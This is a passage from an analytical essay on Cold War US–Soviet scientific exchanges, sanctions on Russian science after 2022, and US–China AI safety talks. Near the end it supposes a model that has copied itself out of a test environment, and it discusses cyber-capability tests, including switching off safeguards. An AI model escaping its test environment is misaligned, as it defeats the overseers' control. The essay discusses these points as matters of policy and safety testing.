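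Participants' recollections are most useful when they are specific. Frank Press, who defended the 1980 cuts before Congress, later recalled that a Soviet colleague had introduced him to the mathematician Izrail Gelfand, and that the two taught him methods of computer learning and prediction that he later used in other work. Doel (2025), in *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication*, reprints this recollection beside a much grander one from the physicist Laura Greene, who says two of her mentors worked with Soviet physicists in the 1950s to explain conventional superconductivity. American physicists published that explanation in 1957, two years before the academies signed their first agreement, so the interacademy exchange can't have contributed to it.

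Sher does not add up the gains and losses. Charbonneau writes that Sher presents no clear argument and leaves it "up to the reader" to draw conclusions. According to Graham, Sher thinks the claim that science is international is more a slogan than a reality. Yet part of his case for cooperation is moral. He asks whether we must always be hard-nosed realists or may also follow a vision of a better world, which is a fair question that interviews cannot answer.

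Sher also describes the exchanges as a means of pressure. Kissinger had hoped that the agreements of the 1970s would give Moscow "incentives for restraint", because it would not want to lose them. A student reviewer, in geohistory.today's *Book Review of From Pugwash to Putin*, takes Sher to mean that threats to withdraw cooperation gave Washington the upper hand until 1991. The reviewer makes some factual errors, such as placing a summit between Nixon and Brezhnev in Beijing, and may be overstating Sher's view. Events in Afghanistan don't fit that view well. The Soviet Union invaded when it had 11 agreements to lose, and its troops stayed after it lost much of the cooperation in 1980.

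### The 1980s in memory and in letters

Sher, in a passage quoted by Amramina, writes that the interacademy exchange lost support in the 1980s but kept an "extremely important, if reduced" role. It was the only national programme through which individual scientists in the two countries could pursue their own interests. If he is right, the academy protected something valuable when it exempted individual visits from its moratorium.

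Other participants remember the 1980s warmly. Doel, who wrote her dissertation under the name Amramina, reports that many Americans call the decade the golden age of joint work with Soviet scientists. Michael MacCracken, the climate scientist who had hosted Alexandrov, told her they were "the good old days". Doel attributes this to the previous two decades, when organisers and scientists learned how to run exchanges, built trust and found informal ways around official restrictions.

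This is evidence against the idea that the cuts wrecked scientific relations. But the first half of the decade was very different from the second, when contact grew quickly under Gorbachev. One of Doel's examples, an American ozone instrument on a Soviet satellite, went into orbit only in August 1991. People looking back over thirty or forty years may well remember the bad years and the good ones as a single period. Those who kept working with Soviet colleagues throughout are likely to have the fondest memories.

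Documents from the time record less favorable judgments. David Apirion, a microbiologist from St Louis, went to the Soviet Union for a month on an interacademy visit in 1980. The authorities jailed him for a night because he had openly visited refuseniks and raised their situation at the start of a lecture in Kyiv. He concluded that secrecy and political control left little worth learning from Soviet science, condemned the exchanges as unethical and never took part again. Doel knows his views from a letter in the academy's archive, and a search for veterans of long collaborations would probably have missed him.

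That year, a group of American palaeoclimatologists also had to decide whether to attend a joint symposium in Siberia. Their leader, John Imbrie of Brown University, asked for their views. One refused on principle and also saw some physical risk. Another felt it was time for "a small personal protest". Others wanted to keep personal contacts alive and feared a return to the worst of the Cold War. Four of them went, and an interviewer asking about the trip would naturally start with them.

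Soviet participants' memories are harder to collect. For her dissertation, Amramina interviewed 23 Americans, and very few of those she approached declined. Only 11 Russians agreed. Those who were still working often told her they were too busy, or sent her to a colleague who they said knew more. She thinks the work had meant different things to the two groups. Some Americans saw it as a milestone in their careers, while Soviet scientists had to get through layers of bureaucracy and deal carefully with the security services. Because about twice as many Americans as Russians gave interviews, even a careful historian may make the exchanges sound easier than they were.

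Even well-informed witnesses can get simple facts wrong. Glenn Schweitzer, whom the academy hired in 1985 to help revive its Soviet programme, recalled in 2018 that the academy had stopped its arms control talks with the Soviet academy over Sakharov (Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Glenn Schweitzer's Interview*). His 2004 history for the National Research Council had correctly said that the academy exempted those talks.

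### Scientists as instruments of their governments

Many historians focus more on what governments wanted from scientists than on what scientists remember. Amramina names Jacob Hamblin, Simone Turchetti and Olga Nagornaya among those who stress scientific competition and attempts to use science for political and economic gain. Hester (2016), in *Cultural ambassadors*, describes exchanges of students, teachers and scientists as one of several ways American leaders tried to win hearts and minds. Even historians who admire the exchanges partly agree. Krasnyak (2019), in *How U.S.-Soviet Scientific and Technical Exchanges Helped End the Cold War*, writes that the CIA and KGB kept all scientific contact under their control.

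Yale Richmond, a retired American diplomat who worked on the exchanges for more than twenty years, ranked access to American science and technology first among Soviet leaders' reasons for accepting them. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, a summary of one of his talks, he thought the exchanges also gave Moscow legitimacy and a chance to look cooperative, and helped it satisfy intellectuals who were demanding to travel. These other benefits complicate any claim that exchanges weakened the Soviet system, because a government that gains prestige abroad and can reward loyal scientists with trips to America may become stronger, at least for a while.

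Richmond inferred these aims from how Soviet officials behaved, since Moscow never published them. His list is still influential, and Amramina traces statements in recent histories about the Soviet hunt for Western technology to his 2003 book. The Farewell papers independently confirm that hunt. The evidence is weaker that Moscow wanted prestige or an outlet for restless intellectuals.

Amramina replies that scientists knew perfectly well what their governments were doing. "We were no fools," the American geologist Bob Hamilton told her. He had talked to the first three Soviet visitors in his field in 1973 and decided they were real scientists. In the environmental programme she studied, politicians gradually lost interest once they had got their publicity, and scientists kept the best projects going.

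Her evidence shows that participants were not simply tools, but it comes from earth science projects that lasted. She found that other projects under the same agreement failed. Her evidence also doesn't resolve the security objection, because a Soviet seismologist could be a sincere colleague and still have to report to the KGB on what he had seen.

### Did exchanges undermine the Soviet system?

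Schweitzer wrote in 2004 that scientific cooperation had "undoubtedly contributed" to the unravelling of the Soviet Union. In his account, Soviet visitors noticed that Western scientists worked openly and rigorously criticised one another's research. Some began to doubt that authoritarian rule was compatible with scientific progress. In the 1980s, visitors also saw personal computers in ordinary offices and laboratories, while Soviet schools could not give pupils any practice on one. Schools in Akademgorodok, a science city in Siberia, had a few computers only because parents at the local computer centre had diverted machines whose absence would not be noticed at stocktaking. He argues that Soviet leaders came to see that central planning could not keep up.

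This is plausible, but "undoubtedly" is too strong. Schweitzer does not name an official who changed his mind because of a visit. Parents in Akademgorodok knew their children had no computers without going to California, and the Soviet Union employed many people to read Western technical literature. Visits may have made the gap more vivid to people who already knew about it.

Graham argues that working with Western colleagues made Russian scientists unusually supportive of democracy, because scientific values such as transparency and fairness influenced their politics. But they may have learned those values from science rather than from Western colleagues. Sakharov, for example, was a dissident long before he was first able to travel abroad, in 1988.

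Richmond (2003), in *Cultural Exchange and the Cold War*, makes the much broader claim that communism ended as a consequence of contact with the West, particularly the United States. About 50,000 Soviet citizens, including scientists, dancers and athletes, visited the United States on exchanges between 1958 and 1988. When the first Soviet students saw an American supermarket, they thought it was a fake built to impress them. Richmond believes that visitors came home with a new idea of normal life and stopped trusting the Soviet media. Because many of them belonged to the elite, their doubts reached people who could change the country.

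American officials had hoped for something like this. In a speech in Helsinki, Richmond (2009) listed the aims in a National Security Council study from before the first agreement. One was to end Soviet isolation by giving the country a broader view of the world and of itself. Richmond also quotes Allen Kassof, who ran American academic exchanges with the Soviet bloc for many years. He thought that many participants began as loyal members of the establishment and came to see a need for basic change. They did not join the dissidents, and some were hostile to them.

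Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists thought that Soviet visitors came to trust Americans more but also to fear them more, while Americans who went to the Soviet Union came to trust it less and fear it less. His view of the American visitors agrees with what Byrnes found among American scholars. His view of the Soviet visitors suggests that they could be impressed by American life and still go home worried about American power.

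### Two students at Columbia

Richmond's two best-known examples, Alexander Yakovlev and Oleg Kalugin, were among the four Soviet students who went to Columbia University in New York in 1958. He says President Eisenhower had wanted to invite 10,000 Soviet students at American expense, but the two governments agreed on 20 and exchanged only 17 in the first year.

Yakovlev studied American history and politics. He told Richmond he spent most of his time in the library and read more than 200 books he could not have read at home. He later became the chief promoter of glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of greater openness, and protected the editors who created the country's first independent press.

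In 1997 Kalugin told Richmond that exchanges had been "a Trojan Horse" that did much to erode the Soviet system. Kalugin had been a young KGB officer in training when the KGB in New York told him to behave like an ordinary student and not to recruit anyone. He saw more than a hundred films, visited a strip club and won election to the student council. He later became a KGB major general, then joined a reform group within the Communist Party and won a seat in parliament.

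Both men became reformers only after they had returned home. Richmond writes that Yakovlev was still a convinced communist when he returned, and more than 25 years passed before glasnost. During that time Yakovlev also spent ten years as ambassador to Canada, far longer than he had spent at Columbia. But he said that Columbia had meant more to him than Canada, which is Richmond's best evidence for his case. Kalugin spent the same year in New York and then made his career in Soviet intelligence. By the time he praised exchanges, he had broken with the KGB and was living in the United States.

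Kalugin's case supports the critics equally well. At least one of the first 17 Soviet students was an intelligence officer, and a year exploring New York was presumably useful training for him even if he stole nothing.

These careers are still harder to interpret because the Soviet government chose the students and the KGB cleared everyone who travelled. They picked people they trusted, many of whom were already rising, so it isn't surprising that some later became powerful. To show that the trip changed them, a historian would need to compare them with similar officials who stayed at home. Richmond relies on interviews and his own experience, which can show that some visitors believed America had changed them, but not how many others were unaffected.

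Neither man was a scientist, although most of the Soviet visitors on their programme worked in science or engineering and had come to use American laboratories. That programme, which IREX later ran, accounted for only about 4 per cent of the 50,000 visitors in Richmond's total.

### Soviet specialists on America

The historian Sergei Zhuk has better evidence about a larger group, Soviet specialists in American history, politics and culture. In *Academic Détente*, Zhuk (2013) used more than seventy interviews, memoirs, IREX's files and the reports that Soviet visitors wrote for their own authorities, so he could compare accounts of the visits from both sides. One of his sources recalled that only one or two lucky people got to the United States in 1961–62. Under Brezhnev, from 1964 to 1982, these specialists made almost 600 visits, most of them during détente.

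Exchange participants brought back documents, books and friendships, and some of them changed how Soviet universities taught American history. Richmond describes Nikolai Sivachev, who came to Columbia in 1961 to find out why the United States had had a New Deal in the 1930s rather than a communist revolution. Twelve years later he headed the Communist Party cell at Moscow State University. He arranged for American professors to lecture there every year, and several told Richmond that they gave the same lectures in Moscow as at home.

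Sivachev made the Soviet system more open without rejecting it. Zhuk explains such people using the French thinker Michel de Certeau's idea that people can turn an official system to their own purposes while staying inside it. This describes Sivachev better than Richmond's remark that the visitors "were conquered".

The same specialists also served the state. Zhuk found that the KGB normally approved the heads of Soviet centres for American studies or had direct links with them. A former intelligence officer ran the centre at the Institute of World History until 1988. Intelligence services on both sides monitored the visits. In the 1990s many of the specialists emphasised that they had helped to create an international community of scholars, a claim that was by then much safer to make and probably better for their careers.

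Soviet reform also had roots at home. Vladislav Zubok's history of the post-Stalin intelligentsia portrays its members as supporters of a reformed socialism for most of the Soviet period, rather than secret opponents of the state (Not Even Past's *Review of Zhivago's Children*). Richmond acknowledges that many Russians consider glasnost and perestroika, Gorbachev's programme of reform, purely domestic developments. Foreign travel could still have given people who already wanted reform something to compare their country with and some confidence that it could be different.

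Even if Richmond is right about the effect of exchanges, the 1980 cuts are hard to blame for weakening it. Yakovlev had made his trip 22 years earlier, and tens of thousands of others had followed him. A promising young official who missed a visit in 1981 would have had little time to gain influence before Gorbachev took power in 1985. A government that had cut off exchanges in 1960 and not resumed them might have lost much more.

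## How far the record applies to AI safety talks between rivals

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments and universities broke off research ties with Russia much more thoroughly than Americans had with the Soviet Union in 1980. That break is the closest parallel to the 1980 cuts, and researchers have begun to measure its effects. The United States and China have resumed official talks on AI safety while quarrelling over stolen technology and export controls. The Cold War evidence applies only in part to suspending those talks as a penalty.

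### Russia after 2022

The European Commission suspended research cooperation with Russia in March 2022. In June the White House halted federal agencies' cooperation with Russian state-funded institutes, and in August the Treasury imposed sanctions on two leading technical universities. About 15 large publishers stopped selling to Russian institutions. *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026* (Orlova, 2026) lists these measures and cites an estimate by the Russian Academy of Sciences that the country lost access to 97.5 per cent of the world's subscription-based scientific output. The Soviet Union still received journals in 1980, so the present break looks more like the boycott after the First World War.

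The break with Russia is still not total. Orlova writes that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had ended all cooperation with Russia by November 2024. But CERN kept its link with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international body near Moscow, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), a paper by opponents of such sanctions.

Russian science has shrunk, though it is hard to say how much of this the sanctions caused. Russian researchers published 6,265 papers in journals indexed by the Web of Science in January 2022 and 3,282 two years later. The share with a foreign co-author stayed at around 40 per cent, so *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?*, the Times Higher Education article that reports these figures, attributes the decline to Russia's own budget cuts, repression and emigration. The steady share doesn't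 quite justify that conclusion, because joint papers still fell from about 2,500 a month to 1,300, and losing foreign equipment and journals could also have reduced the number of papers by Russians alone.

In *Frontlines and faultlines*, Ding (2026) counted scholars instead of papers. The number publishing from inside Russia fell by more than 60,000 between 2021 and 2023. About 5,500 left and published abroad in 2023, so most of the missing scholars had apparently stopped publishing, at least temporarily. In a working paper on a narrower group, the economist Sánchez Bachiller estimates that the war reduced the citations and output of Russian academic economists by 6 to 10 per cent. Economists need no laboratories, so a shortage of equipment can't explain the drop. The estimate covers the effects of the whole war, though, not just the sanctions.

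Orlova maintains that the cuts did not weaken Russia's natural sciences or technology, because the state protected these fields and China helped. Chinese universities offered Russians laboratories, equipment and contracts, and China now accounts for 22 per cent of Russia's joint publications, more than any other country. But Ding found that scholars who stayed in Russia published less in nuclear physics, plasma physics and parts of materials science. Orlova's claim probably holds for the fields the government most wanted to save but overstates how well the rest fared.

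She thinks the worst damage was to the social sciences and humanities. Nearly all joint fieldwork in Russia funded by Western foundations has ended, and outsiders now know much less about what is happening there. Defenders of the Soviet exchanges feared this loss most. Publication counts do not clearly confirm her view. *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) measures the rate at which nine EU countries worked with Russia on multi-country papers. Between 2021 and 2024, that rate fell from 16.9 to 14.8 per cent in physics and astronomy but rose slightly, from 2.9 to 3.2 per cent, in the social sciences and humanities. The margins of error are wide, and a paper published in 2024 may report work from before the war.

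The West's loss is clearest in Arctic research because much of the Arctic is in Russia. Leaving out Russian field stations makes the data less representative. *Russian dilemma for global arctic science* reports that the resulting bias is in some cases as large as the climate change predicted by the end of the century.

The cuts have worked no better as leverage than those of 1980. The war was still going on, in its fifth year, when Orlova wrote. Since June 2025, foreigners have needed approval from the FSB, Russia's security service, to take part in listed kinds of research. More than 9,000 Russian scientists signed a letter against the war in its first days, but they lost their foreign partners along with everyone else. Orlova would keep the sanctions but aim them at people and institutions that help the war, leaving ties open to other scientists.

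### Where the US-China talks stand

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Two years later, at a summit in Beijing, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

By July, American officials were threatening Chinese AI developers with sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property and breaches of export controls, and Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) described the planned dialogue as at risk. Much of the dispute was about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures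 over potential probes* (2026). It did so again on 9 September, days before the talks, after several US agencies issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the ministry as calling distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies use too.

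Chinese and American officials held the first AI dialogue of the new series in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Linking the two is a weakness, because a tariff dispute could stop the AI talks as well. In 1980, by contrast, the American academy separated its arms control talks from everything it was suspending.

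China may be more likely than the United States to break off AI safety talks, though the debate in Washington tends to be about whether the United States should make them conditional. Beijing has suspended similar talks over Taiwan. It halted climate talks and several military ones in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit, and arms control consultations in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island.

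After a summit in Washington in late September, the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. The Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI that same week (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

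In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the US and China would share methods for testing AI models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

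Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The dispute over AI chips remained unsettled, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on chips among what could upset relations.

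Unofficial dialogue on AI and national security began well before the Geneva meeting of 2024. R. David Edelman, whom Ryan Hass interviewed for Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), has spent seven years in one such dialogue.

### Arguments from the Cold War

People who want the talks to continue whatever else happens are usually thinking of Cold War cooperation on nuclear weapons. In March 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other leading Western and Chinese computer scientists said in a statement issued in Beijing that scientists and governments had worked together at the height of the Cold War to prevent nuclear catastrophe, and they called for similar coordination on AI. The contacts that fit this description are the arms control talks that American scientists exempted from their boycotts. The precedent therefore supports holding AI safety talks but gives little support for keeping every research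 link with a rival.

Critics of sanctions on Russian science use the Cold War differently. *Science for Peace* points out that CERN did not shut out a country's scientists in this way even during the Cold War. That is a fair point about past practice, but the Soviet Union fought no war in Europe on the scale of the one in Ukraine while CERN existed, so the comparison doesn't show that CERN was wrong to do so now.

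Former US officials made the more hard-headed argument to Chow that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Carl Kaysen's panel made much the same argument for the interacademy exchange in 1977. The argument is somewhat weaker for China because Chinese developers publish papers and release models that anyone can download, so Americans can already learn a good deal without talks. But they can't learn from a download what a company found in its private tests, or what went wrong before release.

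Three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, want the American and Chinese governments to get used to talking before there is an AI crisis (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). The experience of the 1980s supports them on timing, since the academies' arms control talks took far too long to arrange for anyone to start them in an emergency. But there is no sign that those talks calmed anyone in the war scare of 1983, when they were already well established. Regular meetings will not be enough unless the participants can reach somebody with authority within hours.

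On the other side, Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and Mike Gallagher, who had chaired a House committee on China, argued in 2024 that Washington should try to win its contest with Beijing rather than merely manage it. They invoked the détente of the 1970s. They were writing about China policy in general, but someone who applied their reasoning to AI might say that friendly talks lull Americans while the rival catches up.

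Détente failed to restrain the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, so nobody should expect AI talks to improve China's behaviour elsewhere. But that doesn't mean suspending the talks would improve it. There is no clear case of the 1980 cuts winning a Soviet concession, and China has responded to American pressure over distillation with threats of its own.

Narrower conditions, tied to an exchange's own terms, have a better record. Max Gottesman wanted to penalise particular breaches of those terms, as the Carter administration did over joint work on ships in ice. An American negotiator could do the same in AI safety talks. If China failed to warn of a serious incident, or handed over worthless test results, Washington could withhold its own warnings or results until that changed. This would enforce the exchange's terms without making it depend on a settlement over Taiwan.

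### What each side would give away

In the AI talks, officials would meet to swap incident reports and descriptions of tests. Nobody would spend a year working at a company, so the talks would involve nothing like the long laboratory stays that worried Americans most in the 1980s. Evidence from the 1970s suggests that such meetings are fairly safe.

Safety knowledge can also help developers build stronger systems. Training models on people's ratings of their answers grew partly out of safety research, and it helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. A method for keeping an AI agent to its instructions would make the agent more reliable, and so more useful to an army as well as a bank. Other safety knowledge is less risky to share. Warning a rival that a certain type of model has copied itself out of a test environment would help the rival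 avoid an accident, but would reveal rather little about how to build the model.

China also has much better ways to get American AI technology than safety meetings. If the US allegations are right, its companies can learn from American models by using them in bulk. They can also read published research and, with a licence, buy Nvidia's H200 chip, though Bessent says they have ordered few. Exchanges were a minor source of technology for the Soviet Union, and safety meetings are likely to be an even smaller one for China.

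Government agencies ran the joint projects of the 1970s, but private companies own the most advanced AI models. Washington can't share a test until a company hands it over, or warn Beijing about an accident until the company reports it. Companies can also bypass their government, as one did over the Grand Coulee Dam. A company with Chinese competitors has its own reasons to keep quiet, and may invoke national security when it is really protecting its market.

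### One test and the four questions

The United States and China have some interest in agreeing on a common way to test whether a model can break into computer networks. Washington wanted to use the September talks to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thinks Beijing fears that American companies will build powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave its infrastructure exposed.

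Such a test has several parts that the governments could share or withhold separately. One is the written procedure, which would specify what sort of network to simulate, how many attempts to allow, whether to switch off the model's safeguards and what result should cause alarm. The others are the simulated network, the tricks testers use to get the best performance out of a model, and the scores of particular models. The procedure is close to what Arthur Alexander called theory and could appear in a journal. The tricks are know-how and could make a model a better hacker. A developer could train a model on the simulated network, which would spoil the test and might teach the model to attack real networks.

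If Washington later suspended this work to punish China, it would deny China very little technology, because Chinese developers can build their own simulated networks. The most sensitive American information would be the testers' techniques and the models' scores, which the United States need not share even while the work continues.

The suspension might also deprive Chinese testers of a standard to compare their results with, and Chinese leaders of a forum in which the United States treats them as equals. As in 1980, it would probably hurt the scientists more than the leaders.

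Cutting off AI safety talks would be very unlikely to change Chinese policy. The Chinese government is willing to accept American chip controls rather than give way on larger matters, so it would hardly give way on them to regain access to a testing procedure.

The example differs most from 1980 in the harm to the United States. Cancelling a workshop on lasers deprived American physicists of some knowledge, but it did not make Soviet lasers more likely to hurt Americans by accident. If a Chinese developer tests badly and releases a model that can attack networks, people anywhere can download it and use it against American hospitals. American officials would also find it harder to judge a Chinese warning, because they would no longer know what the Chinese side meant by a dangerous result.

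One objection is that a common test could give false comfort if China ran it honestly on weak models and kept quiet about strong ones. American seismologists in Kazakhstan could take their own readings, whereas the value of a test score depends on what access the testers had. Each government would need a way to check which model the other had tested, and companies would resist letting foreign inspectors near their best systems.

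### Where the comparison breaks down

Soviet computing was years behind the West's, but the best Chinese AI models are only months behind the best American ones. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making the chips, though he was defending his government's export policy when he said so. Because China is so close, cutting exchanges is less useful for denying it technology and more harmful to the side that imposes the cut. American biochemists experienced this kind of harm when they lost touch with German research after 1914.

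China's strength also means that a real leak would matter more. Chinese companies have the engineers to apply a good idea within weeks, so the Soviet Union's limited success with copying is no reason to expect the same of China.

An AI test that took as long to agree on as the joint projects of the 1970s would be out of date before anyone ran it. After the academy's five-year moratorium, scientists who had met in the 1970s could still resume their exchanges. Five years is longer than the time since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. American and Chinese officials have only just begun to know one another, so they would have far less to resume after a long suspension.
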